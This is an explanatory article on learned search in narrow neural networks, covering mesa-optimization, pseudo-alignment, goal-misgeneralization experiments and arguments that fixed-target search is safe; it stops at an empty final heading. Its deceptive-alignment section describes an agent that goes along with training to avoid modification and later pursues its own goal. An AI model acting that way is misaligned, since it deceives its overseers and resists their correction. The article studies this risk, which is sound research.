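# Learned search with an objective fixed by the training task

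## What a search with a fixed objective is

In computing, a search is a procedure that develops several candidate solutions to a problem, compares them and keeps some. Programmers write the searches used in route planners and chess programs, but a neural network can also acquire a search in training, called a learned search. Some networks trained on one narrow problem, such as finding paths in graphs, filling in Sudoku grids or pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, appear to search in their internal activity or in the text they produce before an answer. A learned search has a fixed objective if the network was trained on only one task, so that what counts as a solution never varied.

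There are two views on whether the search in these networks is safe. One is that it can go wrong by following a criterion that differs from the training objective, because training checks only the answers on the training examples, and a search with another criterion may give the same answers there. The other is that a search that can look only for short paths or legal grids is safe, since no one can give it a different target.

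### Training, and the objective inside the network

A neural network is a large arithmetic function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Designers choose a score, and an automatic procedure, usually gradient descent, changes the parameters in small steps to improve it. If the training examples come with correct answers, the score is a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from those answers. If the network acts in a game or a simulated world, the score is a reward that accumulates as it acts, and training raises the expected total.

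*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual vocabulary for what may happen inside a trained model. Its glossary defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches over possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar for those that "do well according to some internally-represented objective function". The definition depends on what a system computes, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer searched among possible caps and the cap itself doesn't search. Most image classifiers don't search either; gradient descent searched among possible classifiers during training.

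Gradient descent is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible parameters. The loss or reward by which it selects them is the base objective. A trained network is a mesa-optimizer if it also searches over options and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This internal objective is the mesa-objective (*mesa* was chosen as the Greek opposite of *meta*, "below" as against "above"). The mesa-optimizer is the network itself when it runs this kind of search, not a small agent hidden inside it.

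The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that gave good results on the training examples. No programmer writes it down, and it can differ from the base objective in several ways. After training, the base objective no longer influences the network's output, so a mesa-optimizer's behaviour depends only on its mesa-objective.

Training does not necessarily produce a search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network doesn't need search for that game. For a long maze, however, a list of every turn is longer than a general method for finding a way through any maze. If training favours compact solutions, it may therefore produce the general method, in principle even when the training data contain only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues offered this as an argument about what training might do, and determining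 whether a given network searches requires inspecting it.

### Hand-written searches

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. For example, towns and the roads between them form a graph. The basic search procedures all keep a list, called the frontier, of nodes they have reached but not yet explored. They repeatedly take a node from this list and add its new neighbours.

Breadth-first search explores nodes in the order it found them, so it covers everything one edge from the start, then everything two edges away, and so on. It returns a route with the fewest edges, regardless of their length. Fleck's *Search*, lecture notes from the University of Illinois, gives an example from the road map of western Massachusetts. From Easthampton to Whately, breadth-first search returns the route through South Hadley and Amherst, which has three edges and is 34 miles long. The shortest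 route, through Northampton, Florence and Hatfield, has four edges and is 19 miles long.

Uniform-cost search fixes this by always expanding the frontier node with the lowest path cost from the start. Breadth-first search can stop as soon as it finds the goal, but uniform-cost search must continue until the goal has the lowest path cost in the frontier, because it may still find a lower-cost path to the goal.

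A* (pronounced "A-star") came out of a Stanford robot project called Shakey around 1968. It adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far. For roads, the estimate can be the straight-line distance to the goal, and it directs the search towards the goal instead of letting it spread in all directions. A* returns the lowest-cost route as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost and the program updates a node whenever it finds a lower-cost way there. If the estimate is zero everywhere, A* is the same as uniform-cost search.

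Depth-first search follows one line of choices as far as it goes before trying another. It returns the first solution it finds, regardless of its length or cost. Slides on constraint problems from the University of Texas at Austin describe backtracking search as a depth-first search that gives a value to one unknown at a time and checks the rules after every step. When no value fits, the program undoes its latest choice and tries the next value.

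Klein and Abbeel, in *Search*, slides for an introductory course at Berkeley, treat these procedures as one algorithm with different rules for choosing the next frontier node. They note that a programmer can write the code once and pass in the queue as a variable. Breadth-first search reliably returns routes with the fewest edges, yet its code contains no formula that scores a route by its edges. The program favors these routes because of the order in which it takes nodes from the queue. It is unclear whether that order counts as the "internally-represented" objective in the definition of an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition exists. Someone who takes a trained network apart to find its criterion may find only an order of exploration.

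### Sudoku and Sokoban

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid divided into nine three-by-three boxes. Some cells already hold digits, called clues. The solver fills the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution. Backtracking finds it by putting a digit in an empty cell, checking the row, column and box, and moving to the next cell. When no digit fits, it goes back and changes an earlier one.

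Sudoku is a constraint problem, which course notes from the University of Illinois distinguish from path-finding. A path-finding solver is given the goal and needs a route to it, while a constraint solver is given only the conditions that a goal must meet, and its route doesn't matter. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the solver never has to choose between correct grids. Its criterion can only rank grids that are incomplete or break a rule.

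In the game Sokoban, the player walks around a walled floor and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so some moves can't be undone. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Greedy play therefore fails on many levels, which is why researchers use the game to study planning.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on ten-by-ten levels with four boxes each. The reward was −0.1 for every step, +1 for placing a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. A player who starts with no box on a target and solves the level in *n* steps thus collects 4 + 10 − 0.1*n* points, which is 10 for a 40-step solution and 8 for a 60-step one. The base objective therefore rewards both solving the puzzle and doing so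 in fewer steps.

### Reading a network from outside

While a network works on an input, its internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers, such as the direction in which the player will next leave a given square. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that information.

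They may contain it without the network making any use of it, so researchers add a causal intervention. They change the activations and watch whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. The method of Taufeeque and colleagues is easy to write down. Let *h* be the activations and *p* the direction in which the probe reads them, so that *h·p* is the probe's reading. To raise the reading to a chosen value α with the smallest possible change, replace *h* by

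*h′* = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h·p*) / ‖*p*‖².

Multiplying out shows that any reading below α becomes α. A probe can be accurate even when editing the activations along it rarely has the intended effect. The probe for the player's direction scored 72.3 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, but editing along it changed the player's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases. The probe for the direction in which each box would move scored 86.4, and editing along it worked in 49.3% of cases, so only the direction of the boxes had much effect on what the network did.

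Neither tool alone is enough to show that a network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for a process that generates several full or partial plans, evaluates them and selects the best. By this definition, a network can hold one plan and keep revising it without searching.

### Four things that "fixed" can mean

The statement that a task fixes the objective of a search is ambiguous, because a task can hold some parts of a search problem constant while varying others. Klein and Abbeel divide a search problem into a state space, a set of actions with their costs, a start state and a goal test.

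The *instance target* is the particular goal given in the input. For a path-finder, it is the end node, which might be node 17 in one prompt and node 2 of a different graph in the next. This target is not fixed, since anyone who writes a prompt can change it, and the network is useful only because the target can vary.

The *selection criterion* is the rule by which the search prefers one candidate to another. In both prompts the correct answer was the path with the fewest edges, and the training prompts never included a request for the longest path, the lowest-weight path, or a path that avoids node 5. The criterion never appears in the input, so a user cannot specify a different one there. This is usually what people mean when they call the objective of such a network fixed. Training held constant which answers earned a good score, but it did not directly set the rule that the network uses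 to produce them.

The *procedure* is how the search proceeds, which may be breadth-first, depth-first, or something with no textbook name. Two networks can use the same criterion but different procedures. In hand-written code, changing the procedure may also change the criterion, as with the queue in breadth-first search.

The *domain* is the range of things that the search can represent, and it limits which criteria are possible. Klein and Abbeel count states for the arcade game Pac-Man on a small board. A search for a path from one square to another only needs to distinguish 120 positions. A search for a way to eat every dot must also record which of 30 dots are left, which makes more than 128 billion states. A goal such as "leave no dots" cannot be expressed with only the 120 positions, because those states don't record the dots.

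| | Path-finder | Sudoku network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance target | end node in the prompt | completion of these clues | target squares of this level |
| Criterion that training rewards | fewest edges | no repeated digit | boxes on targets, few steps |
| Domain that the task needs | nodes and edges | digits in 81 cells | walls, floor, boxes, targets, player |

Retargeting means making an existing search pursue a different goal. This can require anything from typing in a new end node to rebuilding what the network can represent.

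### A graph with weights

A learned search's criterion can differ from the base objective even on a task as narrow as path-finding. Suppose designers train a network on graphs whose edges are labeled with weights, using an answer key from a program that picks the path with the lowest total weight. If every weight in the training graphs is 1, a path with *k* edges has a total weight of *k*, so "fewest edges" and "lowest total weight" select the same paths. A network that runs breadth-first search and one that runs uniform-cost search can then both reach a perfect score.

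The network now receives a graph with two routes from S to T. The route S-A-T has two edges of weight 5, and the route S-B-C-T has three edges of weight 1.

Breadth-first search starts at S and finds A and B. It explores A, finds T and returns S-A-T, which has two edges and a cost of 10. Uniform-cost search also starts by finding A and B, at costs of 5 and 1. It explores B first and reaches C at a cost of 2, then explores C and reaches T at a cost of 3. T now has the lowest cost in the frontier, below A's 5, so the search returns S-B-C-T, which has three edges and a cost of 3.

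A network that answers S-A-T has failed by the designers' standard, but it may never have learned to read weights. Every weight in training was 1, so nothing rewarded telling a 1 from a 5 in that position, and a 5 may never have appeared there. The wrong answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the network pursued its own objective, "fewest edges", which served as a proxy for "lowest total weight" until the inputs changed.

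On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Evan Hubinger used a maze example to distinguish a failure of capability from a failure of objective. A network trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and is then given larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost in the larger mazes, which is a failure of capability, or it may navigate them expertly to the arrow, which shows that its skill carried over but its objective was the wrong one. Its behaviour on the training mazes can't show which objective it learned, because seeking the arrow and seeking the exit lead to the same actions there.

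The weighted graph is harder to classify than the maze. The network that answers S-A-T competently found a path with the fewest edges. Taken literally, the definition of the mesa-objective makes "fewest edges" the criterion whether or not the network can read the weights, but the two cases need different repairs. If the network can't read the weights, training it to do so might be enough, but this won't help if it already computes the total weights and still ranks routes by number of edges.

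The easiest test is to vary the weights while keeping the shape of the graph. If the answer ever changes, the network uses the weights in some way. If it never changes, both explanations remain possible, and the next step is a probe. A useful probe looks for sums of weights (2 at C, and 10 at T by way of A), which are not in the prompt and which the network would have to compute. A probe for the printed weights would show little, because they reach the activations directly from the input. Failing to find the sums favours the explanation that the network never learned to use weights, though a linear probe can miss information stored nonlinearly. If a probe does find them, an intervention can raise the total by way of A further, or lower the one at C, to test whether the network switches to S-B-C-T.

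One could also train the network in a way that ensures it can read weights. It would learn to report the total weight of a given route on graphs with mixed weights, and to choose a route on graphs where every weight is 1. If it then correctly reports totals of 10 and 3 for the graph above but still chooses S-A-T, it can read weights, but its choice of route does not follow them. However, the part of the network that adds up weights may be inactive when the prompt asks for a route. Testing for this would again require intervening on the activations while the network chooses.

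## The view that such a search can have a wrong objective of its own

On this view, a learned search may work towards something other than what its designers trained it for, and even a perfect score in training wouldn't rule that out. Hubinger and colleagues give the argument in its standard form, and it starts from how training chooses a network. Write B for the base objective, M for the mesa-objective, θ for the network's parameters and π for a policy, meaning a rule that takes every input to an output. Training looks for

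the θ that maximizes E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) is the policy π that maximizes E[M(π | θ)],

and E stands for an average over the inputs. The second half of the formula assumes that the network pursues its own objective perfectly. M affects the score only through the policy. If two mesa-objectives lead to the same outputs on every training input, they earn the same score, and the score gives training no grounds for preferring one to the other.

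Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not on all the inputs it might receive. An example is a network trained on small mazes that seeks the green arrow instead of the exit. Since many objectives fit any limited dataset and few of them are right, they conclude that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training would be pseudo-aligned.

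Counting the possible objectives isn't enough to support that conclusion, because training may find some much more easily than others. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect training to favour proxies. A proxy can save computation when the network runs. Humans, for example, care directly about food and pain, and don't have to calculate how each meal affects the number of their descendants. There are also many possible proxies, so some can be simpler to encode than the base objective. Finally, gradient descent builds a network in small steps, each of which has to improve on what is already there. Pursuing a proxy requires a model of how actions affect the proxy, while pursuing the base objective may require both that model and a model of how the proxy affects the base objective, so a network might become good at pursuing the proxy first.

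These reasons are weaker when the base objective is simple. Suppose training finds objectives with short descriptions first. There are 2ⁿ − 1 binary descriptions shorter than one of *n* bits, so a 5-bit objective has 31 possible rivals and a 20-bit one has over a million. To exclude them all, training would have to include, for each rival, a situation in which it leads to a worse result than the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that this gets exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex. The relevant complexity is how hard an objective is to encode in the network's parameters, which may have little to do with its length in English. "Fewest edges" looks like a short description, so a path-finder should be one of the easier cases if that criterion is also easy to encode.

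More data may not help either. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But a network that maximizes button presses takes the same actions as one that maximizes light, and training scores only actions, so it can't favor one network over the other.

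### Three forms of pseudo-alignment

The examples above are cases of *proxy alignment*. Hubinger and colleagues describe two simple cases with a cleaning robot. A robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor cleans the floor as a side effect, until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans the floor as a means to that end, until it finds the soil in a potted plant. More generally, some third factor improves performance on both the search's own objective and the training objective during training. For a path-finder trained on graphs where every weight is 1, that factor is leaving out unnecessary edges, which lowers both the number of edges and the total weight.

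*Approximate alignment* occurs when the network can't represent the base objective exactly. A path-finder that adds up weights might lose precision on large sums and treat all totals above 50 as equal. It would choose correctly on training graphs with totals below 50, but on a larger graph it might choose a route of weight 90 over one of weight 60, even though its objective doesn't favor heavy routes.

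In *suboptimality alignment*, the network gives good answers because its search is too weak to find what its objective ranks highest. For example, a path-finder might prefer the route with the most edges, but search breadth-first and have time to complete only one route. Breadth-first search completes a route with the fewest edges first, so the path-finder answers every training question correctly. Given more time, it would compare several routes and return a long one. It is unclear why training would produce this preference, because a search that completes only one route never compares routes. Still, the example suggests a test for networks that can run for a variable number of steps, which is to run them longer than in training and see whether their answers get worse.

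### Which tasks favour search

All of this assumes that the network searches, which Hubinger and colleagues expect only on some tasks. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, but chess and Go have too many positions for training to prepare a response to each. The best chess and Go programs at the time combined learned judgement with a hand-written tree search.

They illustrate the difference with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend on a task with *N* different instances, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend them on tuning responses in advance, or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that does *x* bits of search by itself on whichever instance it receives. Advance tuning has to be divided among all the instances, while the network's own search applies in full to each. Every instance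 thus receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives *f*′(*x*) = *N*. Building more search into the network is worthwhile until one more bit of it takes *N* bits of training. For example, suppose *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², a function made up for illustration. With two instances, the best *x* is 1, and each instance receives 50.5 bits instead of the 50 it would get without search. With twenty instances, the best *x* is 10, and each receives 10 bits instead of 5.

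Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy is too strong for most tasks. The model still shows why a narrow task can favour search. They suggest restricting tasks heavily as one way to make mesa-optimizers less likely, but a path-finder is restricted only in the kind of question it answers. It may receive a different graph every time, so *N* is very large, as it is for Sudoku and Sokoban.

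Their other reason is compression, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses, as in the example of the long maze. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) make the same point with a book of chess openings, which a much shorter program might reproduce by looking ahead. But they also give reasons to doubt that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would learn such a program. Looking ahead takes more computation than looking up an answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces a word. Its layers don't share parameters, so it has to learn a routine separately at each point where the search needs it, and much of the compression is lost.

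Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect pressure for speed to make search less likely, and memory carried from step to step to make it more likely. This makes search more plausible in a recurrent network, which reuses the same parameters at every step, than in a transformer that answers in one pass. They add that where a search does arise, pressure for speed favours one that follows a proxy that is quick to compute.

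### Experiments in which behaviour followed a proxy

No experiments supported this argument in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks on simple video games and tested them on levels that separated the reward from a likely proxy. The agents saw only the screen's pixels, and the standard training run covered 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps. Langosco and colleagues call a failure of objective, as opposed to one of capability, *goal misgeneralization*.

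In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so it didn't ignore the coin altogether. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

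"Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right". The training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the learning of the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to them. One correct reward had produced two different proxies in the same system. A network may therefore have no single objective to find, and the component that looks most like an objective may not match the goal its actions pursue.

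Two experiments used mazes. In the first, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Adding some variety to the training didn't fix this as quickly as it did in CoinRun. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In the second maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When the researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

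*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that whether choosing the gem is a mistake depends on what the designer meant. The follow-up used small mazes without dead ends, where even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects in time. Because reaching an object there is weak evidence of skill, the follow-up plots each agent's preferences together with its capabilities.

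In the last game, Keys and Chests, the proxy was imperfect even in training. An agent needs a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

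These results show that training with a correct reward can produce competent behaviour aimed at something else, but not that a search was responsible. The agents were feedforward networks, without memory from one step to the next, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization. Their formal test for goal-directedness, which they applied to artificial paths through a grid, checks whether a path fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a fixed table of reactions. An agent can pass this test without comparing any options internally.

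Later work mostly concerns how much variety training needs. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), which shares the game's name, describes an agent that generalized to the coin after it kept learning in the test levels without any reward information. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to keys and chests and sorts training levels by whether they separate the goal from the proxy. A level with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly does, because an agent that values keys for their own sake makes long detours. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the same agent still ends up opening chests, so the goal and the proxy mostly aren't separated. On search itself, researchers have since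 claimed to find a mesa-optimizer in a Sokoban network, and others have redirected a maze network by editing its activations.

### Wrong goals without a search

Matthew Barnett, who had first suggested the keys-and-chests game, argues in his post *malign generalization without internal search* that a network can follow the wrong goal without searching, so it may be wrong to focus on search, as the theory of mesa-optimizers does. He imagines a spacecraft that learns to land on a pad between two flags. In training the pad is always red, and the craft learns three rules. If red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it swaps the two, and if red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. Given a blue pad and a red crater, it flies competently to the crater, even though it has compared no plans and contains no score for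 ranking them.

In the comments on the post, Hubinger replied that such a system does have an objective, determined by a list of cases, and that the list would be fairly easy to read out of a network. He also thought, though he was unsure, that only a system that uses search could be capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that one can invent an objective for anything after the fact, even a calculator, and that a tool built to find an objective inside the network would fail on his spacecraft.

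Barnett's point also applies when part of the system does search, because the fault may lie in the rule that calls the search. Suppose a path-finding network was trained on prompts that always put the end node last, and it learned to read its target from that position. If a new prompt format puts the start node last, the network will search correctly for a path to the wrong node. Its selection criterion is still "fewest edges", and only the target it reads from the prompt is wrong.

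Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, granted in a comment on an earlier post by Barnett that talk of mesa-optimization is too specific for the practical worry. He wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion used to select it, whether or not the system is an optimizer. That seems the right position to fall back on. Barnett's spacecraft example shows that systems other than searches can go wrong in this way, but this doesn't weaken the underdetermination argument, which applies to anything that training selects by its outputs. The example does limit what one can infer from behaviour. A path-finder that gives wrong answers on new graphs may have a wrong criterion, or may have learned a few shortcuts and no criterion.

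### How much room one task leaves

CoinRun is a single narrow game, yet its training levels didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall or moving right. A narrow task can therefore leave rival criteria in place. Ruling them out takes training examples on which the criteria lead to different results, and random graphs provide many of these. For example, a path-finder that preferred routes through low-numbered nodes would soon give a wrong answer and lose score.

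Some of the remaining rival objectives are harmless. A path with *k* edges visits *k* + 1 nodes, so "fewest edges" and "fewest nodes" agree on every graph. Others agree only on the kind of graph used in training and differ when graphs have weights, one-way edges or many more nodes. The argument of Hubinger and colleagues applies unchanged to these objectives.

In Sudoku, a wrong objective has less room to change the answers and more room to change how the solver reaches them. "Every row, column and box adds up to 45" is true of all correct grids, but it is also true of a grid filled with fives, so a solver that relied on it alone would often complete puzzles wrongly in training. Two better criteria are the number of clashing pairs and the number of missing digits, each added up over all rows, columns and boxes. Both are zero only on correct grids, but they rank incorrect grids differently.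 A row with three 4s and no other repeats has three clashing pairs, and a row with two 4s and two 7s has only two, while both rows lack two digits. A solver that always reaches zero gives the same answers under either criterion. The answers can differ only if the solver stops early or the clues allow no solution, so that it returns an incorrect grid.

### Deceptive alignment in a network that sees only graphs

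Hubinger and colleagues regard *deceptive alignment* as an especially dangerous kind of proxy alignment. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective during training only to prevent training from changing its own objective. In their example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid for five rounds. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the agent only after round one or round two, and will do so if the agent goes to B. An agent that goes to B in the first round therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A twice can then go to B three times. The agent's own objective thus favours going to A until training ends.

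This requires three things. The agent's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The agent must model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

A network trained from scratch on graphs is unlikely to meet any of these conditions. Its criterion ranks paths in the graph it has been given, not later graphs. Hubinger and colleagues think that objectives spanning several rounds are most likely to arise where the task rewards planning across rounds, and here each graph is a separate problem. They describe two ways in which a network might come to model its training. It could learn about training from its inputs, but a list of edges contains no such information. Or training could build in the knowledge piece by piece, because each piece improves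 the score, and they think this could happen even in networks of modest ability. For a path-finder, though, the pieces that improve the score are facts about graphs and about which answers are correct. Knowing that a wrong answer changes the parameters wouldn't help it find a path, so that knowledge wouldn't improve the score.

If the first condition fails, Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to act on its own objective all the time. This would help in testing a path-finder, because a wrong criterion would show up on any test graph where it changes the answer. The difficulty would be thinking of the right graphs. The same can't be assumed of a large language model further trained on graph problems. Its inputs may now be only edges, but its earlier training text may well have described how people train and test such models.

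## The view that such a search is safe because its target cannot be changed

A path-finder that receives only lists of edges has no information about its own training, which makes deception unlikely. People who consider such a network safe go further, arguing that because it can only look for paths, it has no other goal and no one can give it one.

1. The instance target arrives with each input. The prompt supplies an end node, and the network keeps nothing of it when the next prompt comes.
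2. The selection criterion is part of the procedure. A user can enter another end node, but there is nowhere to enter "most edges" in place of "fewest edges".
3. The network can represent only its own domain, which here means nodes, edges and paths.
4. It therefore can't plan about anything outside that domain, such as its users or the computer it runs on.

The fourth step follows from the third because a search can compare only options it can represent. The second step needs separate support because a search with a small domain can still accept a new criterion. A route planner, for example, can look for either the fastest route or the shortest.

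### Bounded tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives general reasons for the last two steps. Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictures superintelligent AI as a collection of systems that each perform a service, such as translation, whereas earlier writers typically pictured a single agent with goals of its own. His 2018 EA Global talk of the same name describes such systems as doing something that someone wants in bounded time and with bounded resources. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report describes a superintelligent Google Translate that might handle hundreds of languages and their puns but would still be a translation app, with no desire to take over the world.

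One of Drexler's reasons is that optimizing a machine for one task limits what else it can do, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, an efficient path-planning system will never provide translation services, because the ability to translate would use resources without helping it find paths. Drexler adds that the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and must penalize resource use and side effects.

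Training a small path-finder may not meet the condition about resources. The loss counts wrong answers, and a network of fixed size typically does the same amount of computation whether or not all its parameters contribute, so some parameters could compute something useless without lowering the score. Still, a network is unlikely to acquire anything as complicated as translation this way, because its training would not reward the intermediate stages.

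Where training does remove abilities a network doesn't need, it can work against the right criterion. If every edge in the training graphs has weight 1, the network can find the shortest path by counting edges, so an optimizer that removes unneeded abilities would also remove the ability to add up weights. The pressure that makes the network narrow therefore also makes it more likely to minimize the number of edges instead of the total weight.

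Drexler's other reason concerns information. Information that is absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be absent from its internal state and outputs. For example, a path-finder that has only ever received pairs of node numbers can't represent its users. A system can infer some things that its inputs don't state, but only within limits. It couldn't infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that involves no language. This reason doesn't depend on what training penalizes, so it is the better support for the third step.

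However, missing information limits what a network can represent, but doesn't determine which objective its search uses. Nodes and edges are enough to define "most edges" or "avoid even-numbered nodes" as well as "fewest edges". The reasoning also fails for a large language model fine-tuned to find paths, because its earlier training text covered far more than graphs. Drexler thinks a system with broad knowledge of the world can also stay focused on its task, but its focus would then have to come from its training rather than from missing information.

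Drexler doesn't treat narrowness as a guarantee of safety. He writes that the services model by no means ensures harmless behaviour, that people can put strongly optimized systems to bad uses, and that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways.

### A search that accepts many goals

The second step, about the criterion, is easiest to understand by contrast with a search that can be given a new criterion. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, uses the term *general-purpose search* for a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Wentworth thinks people can do this, and gives the example of someone he calls Benito, whose job over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

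In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth had already suggested that researchers find such a search inside a trained network, find the network's internal representation of whatever they want it to pursue, and make that the search's goal, or mesa-objective. He acknowledges that the network may not contain a retargetable search, or may not represent the desired goal in a form that people can find. He also wouldn't rely on the method for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He adds that if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search, a system without it may not be very dangerous. This is close to the view that a search is safe if its target cannot be changed, though he offers it only as a possibility.

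Whether a search counts as general-purpose depends on its range of goals. Wentworth's example of a retargetable search is a path-finding algorithm such as A*, which accepts any start and end point in a graph. By that standard, the path-finding network is also retargetable, since each prompt can specify a new end node and only the network's criterion is fixed.

He expects training on varied problems to favour general-purpose search, partly because it is compact. If a procedure needs few parameters, the network's other parameters can take any value, so more of the possible networks implement it and training is more likely to find one. Search is also recursive. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to look for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento, and one procedure that accepts different goals can handle both the whole problem and its parts.

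By this reasoning, a network that learns only shortest paths should search with an end node that varies and a criterion that stays the same. If a shortest path from S to T passes through C, the part from S to C must be a shortest path to C, since a shorter one would also shorten the whole. The parts of the problem therefore have different end nodes but share the criterion "fewest edges". The network never needs a procedure that accepts another criterion, so Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search gives the second step some support. In Sokoban, walking the player around to the far side of a box is a path-finding problem, but choosing which box to push first is not, so a compact procedure might have to accept more than one kind of goal.

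### A subroutine or the whole system

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described two designs that people might have in mind. In the first, the system runs A* as a subroutine, and its other parts choose useful subgoals, turn each into a problem for A*, supply the heuristics and carry out the resulting plan. In the second, the whole system is an A* search. Its weights contain a set of possible states, a set of actions, a way to predict each action's result, and a goal function (the mesa-objective). It converts each input into a starting state, runs the search and takes the first action of the resulting plan.

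Wentworth replied that he was imagining roughly the subroutine. Shah had assumed the opposite, because a subroutine works on whatever problem it receives, and he didn't see what the mesa-objective of a system with one would be. Wentworth explained that he wanted to replace only the goal of the outermost call and leave the search free to set subgoals. Shah then accepted the design as plausible but still expected trained systems to be more closely tuned to their domains.

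A network trained on one path-finding task is closer to the system that literally is a search. As a program, it would be `find_path(graph, start, end)`, and the function body would count edges. A version that accepts a new criterion would be `find_path(graph, start, end, cost)`, where `cost` is a rule the caller supplies. Training would not reward adding the `cost` argument, because its value would be the same every time.

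Shah also doubted that replacing the goal would be enough. If a search only ever has one goal, gradient descent can build in heuristics that work only for that goal, and they would need replacing too. A*, for example, orders nodes by the path length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. Suppose a search measures length by counting edges and has a perfect estimate of how many remain. Someone then changes it to add up edge weights but leaves the estimate as it was. The search is given a graph in which S-A-T has two edges of weight 1 and S-B-C-T has three edges of weight 0.2.

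Node A has a cost so far of 1 and an estimate of 1, for a total of 2. Node B has a cost of 0.2 and an estimate of 2, for a total of 2.2. The search explores A first and reaches T at a cost of 2. Because this is below B's total, it stops and returns S-A-T, even though the route through B costs only 0.6. The search now has the new goal, but it returns the wrong route because the old estimate for B exceeds the true remaining cost.

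Wentworth answered that a system can generate heuristics as it needs them by *relaxing* a problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for instance, gives the straight-line distance as an estimate of the path length between any two points. He expects heuristics to depend more on the environment than on the goal. That may hold for a new end point, but the example above shows that it can fail for a new criterion. Another commenter made a similar point about the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics that are useful only for winning. To make it maximize the number of pawns it ever has, one would have to replace those heuristics and probably recompute its table of endgames.

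In a network trained for one goal, the criterion may be spread over the order in which the network explores, its estimates and its rule for when to stop. This supports the second step of the safety argument, but it also means a wrong criterion would be hard to repair.

### Whether training produces a search at all

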